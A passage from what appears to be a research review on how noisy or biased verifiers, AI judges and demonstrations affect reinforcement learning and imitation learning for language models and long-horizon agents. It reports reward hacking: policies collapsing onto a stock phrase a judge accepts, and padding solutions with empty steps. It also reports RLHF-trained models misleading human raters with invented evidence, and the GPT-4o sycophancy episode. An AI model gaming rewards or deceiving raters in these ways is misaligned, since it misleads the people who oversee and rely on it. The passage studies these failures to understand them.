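The effect of training changed direction at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The model improved whenever J was above zero, barely changed at zero, and lost almost all its ability at −0.1. The theory also predicts that every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, so noise affects only the speed of learning. The runs were too short to test this. When they ended, the model had gained 73% as much at J = 0.7 as with a perfect verifier, and 23% to 40% as much at J = 0.3.

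At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper attributes this to how quickly the last mistakes disappear late in training, but its own formula for that stage predicts a better result for the run with false positives.

The theory's main equation offers a better explanation, because it divides J by the standard deviation of the rewards. When 87% of programs are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones gives a standard deviation of 0.44, while rejecting 70% of the right ones gives 0.19. The policy should therefore improve less than half as fast with false positives as with false negatives. Once most answers are right, false negatives should slow improvement more. That could be why OLMo, on its arithmetic task, lost more from random false negatives than from random false positives at a rate of 50%. Qwen shows a small difference in the other direction, so the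 evidence is mixed.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that models can tolerate more label noise than J alone would suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. It learned nothing when the rewards were reversed on half the questions.

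Plesner and colleagues varied which test verdicts were flipped together. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem and three tests per answer. Each answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. When they flipped all the verdicts on a problem's 16 answers together, the score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free 89.0% at every flip rate they tried up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%.

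These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The damage is clear at higher rates. The best score in each run was on average 8 points lower with 40% flips and 30 points lower with 50%.

They also compared four ways of flipping 10% of the verdicts. The table gives the final score on the validation problems.

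| Verdicts that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All tests on all 16 answers | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test on all 16 answers | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests on one answer | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Each verdict separately | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Flipping the rewards of a whole group generally did less harm, though most of these settings had only one or two runs. Such a flip turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so the answers keep their correct relative positions on average.

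Flipping the labels of individual answers can create reward differences where none should exist. If all 16 answers in a group are right, flipping every label leaves their rewards equal, and the policy correctly learns nothing. If only one label flips, that answer gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26. At a flip rate of 10%, about four in five all-correct groups contain at least one flip. The resulting errors cancel on average, but they make the updates noisier.

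### When random errors lower the final accuracy

Some models ended up worse after training with random errors. OLMo finished at 80.0% instead of 93.5% when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, depending on the model and setting.

One reason is that the number of training updates is fixed. If noise halves the speed of learning, training stops before the policy catches up. More updates would solve this but would take more computing time.

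A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because random errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the policy settles where the two balance, and that point depends on J. Suppose half the initial answers are right and the penalty is strong. If the verifier flips one verdict in five, J is 0.6 and the policy keeps about 60% of the improvement it would have made without noise, however long it trains.

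El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed budget and a KL penalty but left out clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the training method caused part of the drop in score.

The choice of model matters too. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. The theory of average behaviour predicts only slower learning at that value. But a policy learns from a limited sample of answers, and chance fluctuations can make a correct approach disappear. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population. A model that seldom finds the right approach may be more vulnerable to this when noise weakens the signal, but no experiment has shown that it caused Llama's collapse.

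### Wrong answer keys and weak tests

Errors in real training data are neither redrawn at random each time nor planted by a researcher as trigger words. Zhu and Kang studied answer keys that stayed wrong throughout training. They started from earlier work claiming that a model could learn nearly as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. The wrong key consisted of mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself made on mathematics problems.

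About 16% of those supposed mistakes were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the original checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed these correct labels using GPT-5 Pro, an automatic equivalence checker and a second AI judge, and refined the process by inspecting samples by hand. That left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these labels than after training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. Averaged over several benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

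The model also earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong key than from the correct one. It already tended to make these mistakes, so its answers often matched the wrong key. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the wrong labels were active, and training made the mistakes more likely.

An answer key of random integers from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. This is surprising because a policy will rarely produce a random label, so most of these labels should have been inactive. The damage may have come from rewarding a few lucky guesses. In a group of 16, a single rewarded answer gets an advantage of 3.9, which strongly reinforces whatever led to the guess.

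Zhu and Kang then tested errors made by human annotators. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain-language questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels. This is strong evidence that ordinary annotation errors can matter even for large models, but the experiment did not separate the annotators' shared habits from isolated slips.

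*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from a different natural error. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, consistently accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a set of about 105 extra tests per problem, with five runs of 400 updates for each version. Zhang preregistered the method and success criterion for the main comparison.

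The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points on held-out problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to +0.7. Accuracy on new MBPP problems rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points in either version, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. The result rules out a large loss in this setting, but not a modest reduction in what the model learned.

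False positives were common on problems where an initial audit had found weak tests. On these problems, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. Some correct programs failed because some of the extra tests were defective. Zhang checked every apparent false positive and classified 48% as wrong code.

The share of false positives did not grow during training. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistakes, and the 55 wrong programs rewarded on the most affected problem were all different. The policy produced false positives without learning a trick that worked on many problems. When a wrong program and a right one both pass, they receive the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong one.

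In a follow-up, Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and trained them for 800 updates. The false-positive share still did not grow, although the test on one of the two models could have missed a moderate increase.

### AI judges and human raters

Policies can more easily exploit a judge that responds to general features of an answer, such as a confident tone. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 86.9%, close to the 88.4% from training with actual test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% after about 40 updates and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising.

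Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct test outcomes, but the smaller one's pass predictions were less reliable. The falling score looks like over-optimisation, but each judge had only one run and the researchers did not identify a specific trick that the policy had learned.

Gupta and Joshi describe clearer cases. In one, the judge accepted a stock phrase that contained no solution, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into that phrase as a result. In another, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 updates, mostly onto outputs that contained no answer. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance can determine whether a policy finds a loophole.

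Policies can take longer to exploit more subtle biases. In one study that planted eight biases in AI judges, policies exploited six after 68 to 478 updates, taking longer with those less closely tied to the task, and never exploited the other two. Another study graded medical answers against lists of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a strong judge.

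The type of judge also affects whether the policy exploits it. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the policy exploited the fine-tuned generative judge but not a discriminative one, which outputs a score without writing out its reasoning.

Training can also make a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs.

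On the reading questions, the trained models sometimes invented or selectively quoted evidence for a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The researchers had not asked for any of this. The judges in the study had not provided the training rewards, so the models had learned to produce errors that also convinced new people. People with more time might have caught more of the errors.

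A similar problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

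The usual checks did not stop the release because offline evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy. Users' ratings would not have exposed the problem if they had the same bias that caused it. The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the effect of each.

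### Could the policy find the error and repeat it?

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the policy made the rewarded error during training and, if so, whether the same habit earned reward on many tasks.

| Error | Did the policy produce it? | Did one habit work on many tasks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly drawn random flips | There was no pattern to produce | No | Slower learning, sometimes a lower endpoint |
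| "python" trigger, base models | Yes | Yes | Collapse |
| "python" trigger, instruction-tuned model | No | It could have | Little or no harm |
| The model's own mistakes in the answer key | Yes | No | About 9 points lower |
| Weak tests for short programs | Yes | No | No detectable loss |
| AI judge that accepts a stock phrase | Yes | Yes | Collapse |

Two errors can have the same answers to both questions and still do different amounts of harm. J is zero or negative when a task's answer key is wrong, but weak tests usually still accept correct programs, so J stays at or above zero. This may be why wrong labels lowered the scores of Zhu and Kang's models by 9 points while Zhang found no clear loss. The comparison isn't exact, because the models, tasks and error rates also differed.

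When a policy can exploit the same error on many tasks, the damage depends on whether the rewarded habit replaces the work. A policy that says "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic, while one that invents a program's output has skipped it. Sycophancy may fall between these cases, since agreeing with a user is harmless when the user is right.

Two results do not fit this account well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips it could not have exploited, and random integers in an answer key did more harm than the model's own mistakes. Both suggest that training can fail under noise in ways that J and exploitability do not predict.

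The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. This could make errors look less harmful to training than they are. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse.

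Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. The arithmetic experiments avoid this contamination by generating new sums, and their results for exploitable errors held for both Qwen and OLMo. Tolerance of random noise varied more between models, so a flip rate that is safe for Qwen may not be safe for another model.

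## How do errors add up over the steps of a long task?

Most of the training experiments described so far used tasks that take a single answer. On a task with hundreds of steps, the effects of bias and noise depend heavily on whether the overseer scores every action or only the result.

### Adding up a score for every step

Suppose an overseer scores each of H steps and the agent's reward is the sum. Every score contains the same bias b and a fresh random error with standard deviation σ. The biases add up to bH. The random errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of σ√H, because the variances of independent errors add. The two are equal when

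H = (σ/b)²

With a bias of 0.02 and noise of 0.4, that happens at 400 steps, the same number as for averaged judgments of one output.

| Steps (H) | Total bias, bH | Typical total noise, σ√H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 400 | 8 | 8 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 40 |

The crossover depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. An overseer who misunderstands the agent's aim in one attempt may misjudge all its steps in the same direction. If the random errors of any two steps have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is σ√(H(1 + (H − 1)ρ)). A correlation of 0.1 raises the noise at 400 steps from 8 to 51, and at any correlation above 0.0025 the total bias stays below the noise however long the task is. These errors still cancel across attempts if the overseer's misunderstanding is a new one each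 time.

The table also overstates the harm of the bias, because constant offsets cancel in training. If every attempt takes 400 steps, the bias adds the same 8 points to each. The noise does not cancel, and it gives the difference between two attempts' scores a standard deviation of σ√(2H), or about 11. When attempts are equally long, a constant bias per step is therefore harmless, even over 10,000 steps.

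This changes if the agent can choose how many steps to take. With a bias of +0.02 per step, 50 needless steps add 1.0 to the total reward, as much as succeeding on a task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a single attempt, the noise in those 50 scores has a standard deviation of 2.8, which hides the extra reward. Averaged over 1,000 attempts, the standard deviation falls to 0.09, while the extra reward is still 1.0. If the bias is −0.02 instead, the agent gains by stopping early.

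### When padding pays

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for reward learning, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or end the episode by moving to the third. If every step earns +1, the agent should keep moving, and if every step earns −1, it should leave at once. A learning method that tends to assign positive rewards everywhere will do well when steps earn +1 and badly when they earn −1, regardless of what it has learned about the task.

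This can happen even when the overseer judges every action correctly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal judge that gives a positive reward whenever the agent does what an expert would do in its current state, and no reward otherwise. An agent can still earn more by looping to collect some of those rewards repeatedly than by finishing the task.

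Language models have learned to do much the same. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on competition mathematics. They rewarded it for correct answers, using a reliable check, and added the sum of scores from a *process reward model*, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. The model was less accurate than one trained with the correctness reward alone. Its solutions became longer and included many steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji.

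In one example, the agent had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each. Later steps that consisted of words such as "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but the total reached 146.42. Since a step can earn at most about 1, the solution must have run to well over 100 steps. The process reward model correctly scored the empty steps far below the useful ones, but the agent still had an incentive to keep adding them because each one raised its total.

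Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing itself. When rewards add up, the largest possible total grows with the number of steps, so a policy can gain more from length than from accuracy. In their experiments, training on summed step scores collapsed almost immediately. In their example, a solution starts with three high-scoring planning steps and continues with six steps of working, some of them wrong. Summing makes the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, which stays within the range of a single score however long the solution is. Training then worked about as well as with verifiable rewards.

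Other ways of limiting the total can still leave an incentive to add steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gave 60% of the reward's weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of correct steps. That share can't exceed 1, but a policy can raise it by splitting easy steps. If 2 of 19 steps are wrong, 89% are correct, and splitting the correct ones until there are 39 steps raises the share to 95%. This adds only about 0.02 to the reward, but the policy still learned to split steps. On one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270, with simple additions spread over several steps.

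Rahman and colleagues also tested a scheme that divides each step's score by the number of steps, so that a correct step earns 1 in a one-step solution and 0.1 in a ten-step solution. Under this scheme, the policy put its entire solution into one step. The same policy learned to write longer solutions under one formula and shorter ones under another, so the direction of a length bias depends on the scoring rule at least as much as on the judge.

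### One score for the whole trajectory

An overseer who scores only the final result does not reward padding itself. The total contains one bias and one random error, however many steps the task has, so the comparison between bH and σ√H no longer applies. But the agent also gets far less information. A hundred attempts at a 100-step task produce only 100 scores, compared with 10,000 if the overseer judges every step.

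The simplest policy gradient method shows what this does to training. For each action, the algorithm computes the change in the policy's parameters that would make that action more likely. It adds up these changes over the trajectory and multiplies the sum by the final reward:

update = R × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_H)

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with H, and that a single noisy outcome R scales every term. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives roughly linear growth in this part of the variance under simplifying assumptions. There is no universal rule, however. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the variance also depends on how the terms correlate, what the algorithm subtracts from the reward, and which trajectories the policy produces.

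Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, works less well on long tasks because it compares each attempt with one fixed number, even though two attempts at the same task may be in very different situations after 50 actions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a source of gradient noise, and adds that rare actions increase this noise because they produce disproportionately large updates.

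Li and colleagues link high variance to training runs in which a model improves for hundreds of updates, then suddenly makes a very large update and loses much of its ability. Part of the problem comes from the algorithm, not the length of the task. When they replaced the group average with a baseline that gives more weight to attempts with large accumulated gradients, training remained stable, and groups of 4 answers did as well as groups of 32.

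Random errors in the final score add to this. Suppose success depends equally on H decisions, so that choosing well at one raises the chance of success by 1/H. If about half of all attempts succeed, a learner needs roughly 2H² attempts with each option to detect that effect at two standard errors.

| Decisions (H) | Effect of one good decision | Attempts per option, correct verdicts | Attempts per option, 20% of verdicts flipped |
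|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 200 | 560 |
| 100 | 1 point | 20,000 | 56,000 |

Flipped verdicts multiply the number of attempts by 2.8 in both rows, as they did for comparisons, but this means 36,000 extra attempts per option on the longer task and only 360 on the shorter one. Real policies need far fewer attempts because they learn about many decisions at once and apply what they learn about one decision to others. The table still shows why a flip rate that hardly matters on short problems can add many attempts on long ones.

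A biased verdict also gains influence as tasks get longer, even though it enters the total only once. If the overseer gives an extra 0.02 to agents that end with a confident report, that bonus is worth a fifth as much as one good decision in a 10-step task and twice as much as one in a 100-step task. Confident reporting is also easier to learn than any of the hundred decisions, because the same habit works on every task.

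Splitting the final score into credit for individual steps helps only if the credit is accurate. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when there are few attempts, a rare action that happened to come before a success can receive far too much credit. Chance then determines what the policy learns, even though the overseer's verdict was correct.

### How an imitator's mistakes compound

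An overseer can also teach by demonstration. In *imitation learning*, the learner sees an expert's actions but no rewards, and tries to act as the expert would. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded situation and the expert's action in it as a separate training example. Pretraining a language model to predict the next word is a special case of behaviour cloning.

The difficulty is that the learner's actions determine which situations it meets next. A cloned driver who drifts towards the edge of the road ends up in a position that never occurs in the recordings of a good driver, and is then more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Let ε be the share of steps on which the clone would depart from the expert, measured in situations that the expert gets into, and let each step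 cost between 0 and 1. The clone's expected cost over H steps is then at most

expert's cost + εH²

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the extra loss can be as high as 10, compared with εH = 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

The bound is tight. Since ε is an average over the 100 steps, all the mistakes can fall on the first one. The clone then has a 10% chance of going wrong there, and if it never recovers it loses all 100 steps, for an expected loss of 10, which reaches the bound. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the clone makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses only that step and the ones after it, so the expected loss is about half as large.

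| Steps (H) | Each mistake costs one step | Unrecoverable, spread evenly | Unrecoverable, all at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do after a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger starts by training a clone to imitate the expert. The clone then attempts the task, the expert gives the right action for every situation the clone got into, and DAgger trains a new clone on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to.

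DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then about uεH plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. If the expert can always recover within a couple of steps, u might be 2, and uεH is 0.2 in the 100-step example. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task even for the expert, u is about H and the guarantee is no better than plain cloning's. DAgger therefore helps when mistakes are reversible, and it needs an overseer who knows what to do in situations that a competent person would have avoided.

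### Is the quadratic penalty unavoidable?

Ross and Bagnell analysed a particular method, so a better algorithm might have escaped the penalty. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that in the worst case none can. For tasks with S possible states and N demonstrations, every learner has some task on which its expected loss is at least on the order of

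S × H²/N

and this remains true if the learner can question the expert during its own attempts, as DAgger does. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. With 10 states, 10,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the formula gives 10, leaving out constants. Doubling the length of the task means collecting four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same.

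The result assumes that the learner doesn't know how its actions change the state. In a situation that no demonstration covers, it can't work out what the expert would do or how to get back to situations the demonstrations cover. If the learner does know the effects of its actions, for example because it has an accurate simulator, it can plan a way back. The growth then falls from H² to H^1.5, which would reduce the loss in the example from 10 to 1. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no learner can improve on H^1.5 in general when there are three or more states.

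Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a far more optimistic conclusion by changing three assumptions. First, the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range however many steps it takes, as it does when the overseer scores only the result. Second, the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's. Third, the learner uses one policy for the whole task, so what it learns at step 3 also applies at step 80. The worst cases of Rajaraman and colleagues, in contrast, allow a separate policy for every step.

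Under these conditions, when behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, the clone's shortfall in reward relative to the expert does not depend on H. The proof bounds the difference between the clone's whole trajectories and the expert's instead of adding up errors step by step. If the total reward can grow in proportion to H, the shortfall grows only linearly with H for an expert who acts consistently, but it can still grow quadratically for one whose actions are partly random.

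Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game while varying the number of steps. With the reward scaled to the length of the task, the clone's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task got longer. Small experiments with generated text gave similar but less clear results.

The assumption that the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly does a lot of the work. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped it, as one might for a small model trained to copy a larger one. Their bound on the squared distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's has two parts:

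squared distance ≤ C × (smallest squared distance any available policy can achieve) + sampling error

The sampling error comes from having a limited number of demonstrations and shrinks as the learner gets more. The other term doesn't shrink with more data. Its multiplier, C, grows at least in proportion to H for any method that trains by adding up a loss for each step, even if the method can query the expert. On a 100-step task, a learner that could have come within a squared distance of 0.0001 may end up at around 0.01. Methods that keep C constant exist, but they take too much computation to be practical.

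Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a clone's error while acting can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. For example, a deviation that grew by 5% at each step would be 130 times larger after 100 steps and 17,000 times larger after 200. This can happen even when the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof constructs two systems that the clone can't tell apart using the demonstrations, where the correction that steadies one destabilises the other.

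For such well-behaved systems, the theorem covers only learners that learn solely from demonstrations, don't know the system's dynamics, and produce smooth policies with no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. More complex policies can avoid exponential error growth, and so can simple ones if the expert's data are varied enough. If the system is unstable, no method that relies only on the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

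Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found two fairly simple ways to limit how errors build up. In a stable system, the policy can commit to several actions at a time, which stops it from reacting to its own small errors at every step. If the system is unstable but the expert can stabilize it, developers can add random noise to the expert's movements during demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the data include the corrections the policy will need. Random error in the expert's movements can therefore improve training, as long as the action labels stay correct.

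Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result does not apply to them directly. For discrete actions, Ross and Bagnell's εH² remains the worst case.

### The overseer's own mistakes

All these guarantees compare the learner with the expert, who may be wrong. Foster and colleagues say explicitly that their expert can be any policy and need not be a good one. To find how far the learner falls short of what the designer wanted, the overseer's own shortfall has to go back in:

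total loss = (ideal − overseer) + (overseer − learner)

Each term is the true reward that the ideal policy, the overseer or the learner would earn on the task. More demonstrations, more queries and better algorithms shrink the second bracket but don't affect the first.

Suppose a programmer who demonstrates software repairs habitually skips a test and loses an average of 2 points per task as a result. Suppose also that the gap between the learner and the programmer is 1,000/N points after N demonstrations.

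| Demonstrations (N) | Learner's gap to the overseer | Overseer's gap to the ideal | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.01 |

The programmer's habit of skipping the test accounts for a sixth of the loss with 100 demonstrations, where it hardly seems worth correcting, but almost all of the loss with 10,000. DAgger would not help either, because the programmer would also skip the test in the situations the learner reaches.

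If a demonstrator's mistakes are random, the learner can become better than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator picks the right one of two actions 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, the more common action among 9 demonstrations of the same situation is wrong 2% of the time, and among 25 demonstrations, 0.04%. But if the demonstrator is consistently wrong in a certain kind of situation, the more common action there is the wrong one, and more demonstrations only make the learner more certain of it.

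The learner gets this benefit only if it takes the demonstrator's most common action. A clone trained with the logarithmic loss learns the demonstrator's probabilities. If it samples actions from them, it reproduces the 20% error rate no matter how much data it has. Long tasks add another difficulty, because an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice and has to average over similar ones, as a reward model does.

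Rahman and colleagues had an AI model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. Across 788 steps, the majority verdict agreed with the researchers' own labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. If the model's errors had been independent from one check to the next, with the same 24% chance on each step, the majority would have been wrong only about 1% of the time. Most of the remaining 11% are therefore probably steps that the model tends to misjudge every time, though some may be mistakes in the researchers' labels.

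The two-part formula also understates the harm that bias can do when a policy is trained on an overseer's scores. A learner that perfectly imitates a biased overseer does exactly as well as the overseer, but a policy that over-optimises the overseer's scores can do much worse. For example, a programmer who skips a test still repairs the software, but an agent rewarded by that programmer might learn that a repair only has to look finished.

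### Slips while the agent is working

Label noise affects an agent only through what the agent learns. A *slip* is a random mistake in the agent's own behaviour, such as sampling a wrong command from a policy that nearly always picks the right one. If each step has an independent probability p of a slip that the agent can't recover from, the agent completes H steps with probability (1 − p)^H.

| Steps (H) | Success with p = 1% | Success with p = 0.1% |
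|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

If a slip deletes the only copy of a file at step 30, no later slip will restore it, so repairing slips matters more here than having them cancel out. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step notices and repairs nine slips in ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

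At the same average error rate per step, random errors can cause more task failures than systematic ones. Suppose an agent does the wrong thing at every step on the 1% of tasks that have a particular feature, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 99% of tasks because all its mistakes fall on the other 1%. Retrying can close the gap if there is a reliable way to recognise success. An agent that makes random errors on 1% of steps completes 75% of 100-step tasks within three attempts and 99% within ten, while the agent with the systematic fault fails on the same 1% of tasks every time.

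A model that imitates noisy demonstrations can learn to repeat their random mistakes. If a demonstrator makes a random, unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, a model that samples from the learned probabilities will do the same and finish only 37% of 100-step tasks, even with unlimited training data. It would avoid these mistakes if it always chose the most probable action.

Slips also make it harder to learn from final results. At a 1% slip rate, only about 5% of groups of eight attempts at a 500-step task contain a success. In the other groups, every attempt gets the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) finds that the number of complete attempts needed to estimate an action's value grows exponentially with the number of steps that remain, because each attempt has to get through all of them. Estimating the value of intermediate states avoids this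 exponential growth, but only if those estimates are accurate.

A bias in step scores adds to the agent's reward on every attempt, even when the agent fails. If an agent succeeds 0.7% of the time and gets a reward of 1 for success, that reward averages 0.007 per attempt. This is less than the 0.02 that a biased overseer would give it for one needless step.

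## What is known about language-model agents on long tasks?

Evidence about language-model agents on long tasks is much thinner than the theory. Researchers have audited the checkers that judge agents and measured the agents' own mistakes, but they have seldom trained agents under different kinds of feedback error.

### How much work does one verdict cover?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months. An update in November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. As part of that update, *AI R&D-relevant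 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a task that would take a person 20 hours, with eight attempts in each group and one pass-or-fail verdict per attempt. Each group then yields eight verdicts for work that would take a person 160 hours. GRPO usually applies each verdict equally to everything the agent wrote during the attempt, so one wrong verdict misdirects training on every decision in that attempt.

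The horizon estimates are uncertain, and here too bias matters more than noise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would change it, for example if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

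Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter than those extrapolated from METR's results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

### How reliable are the checkers?

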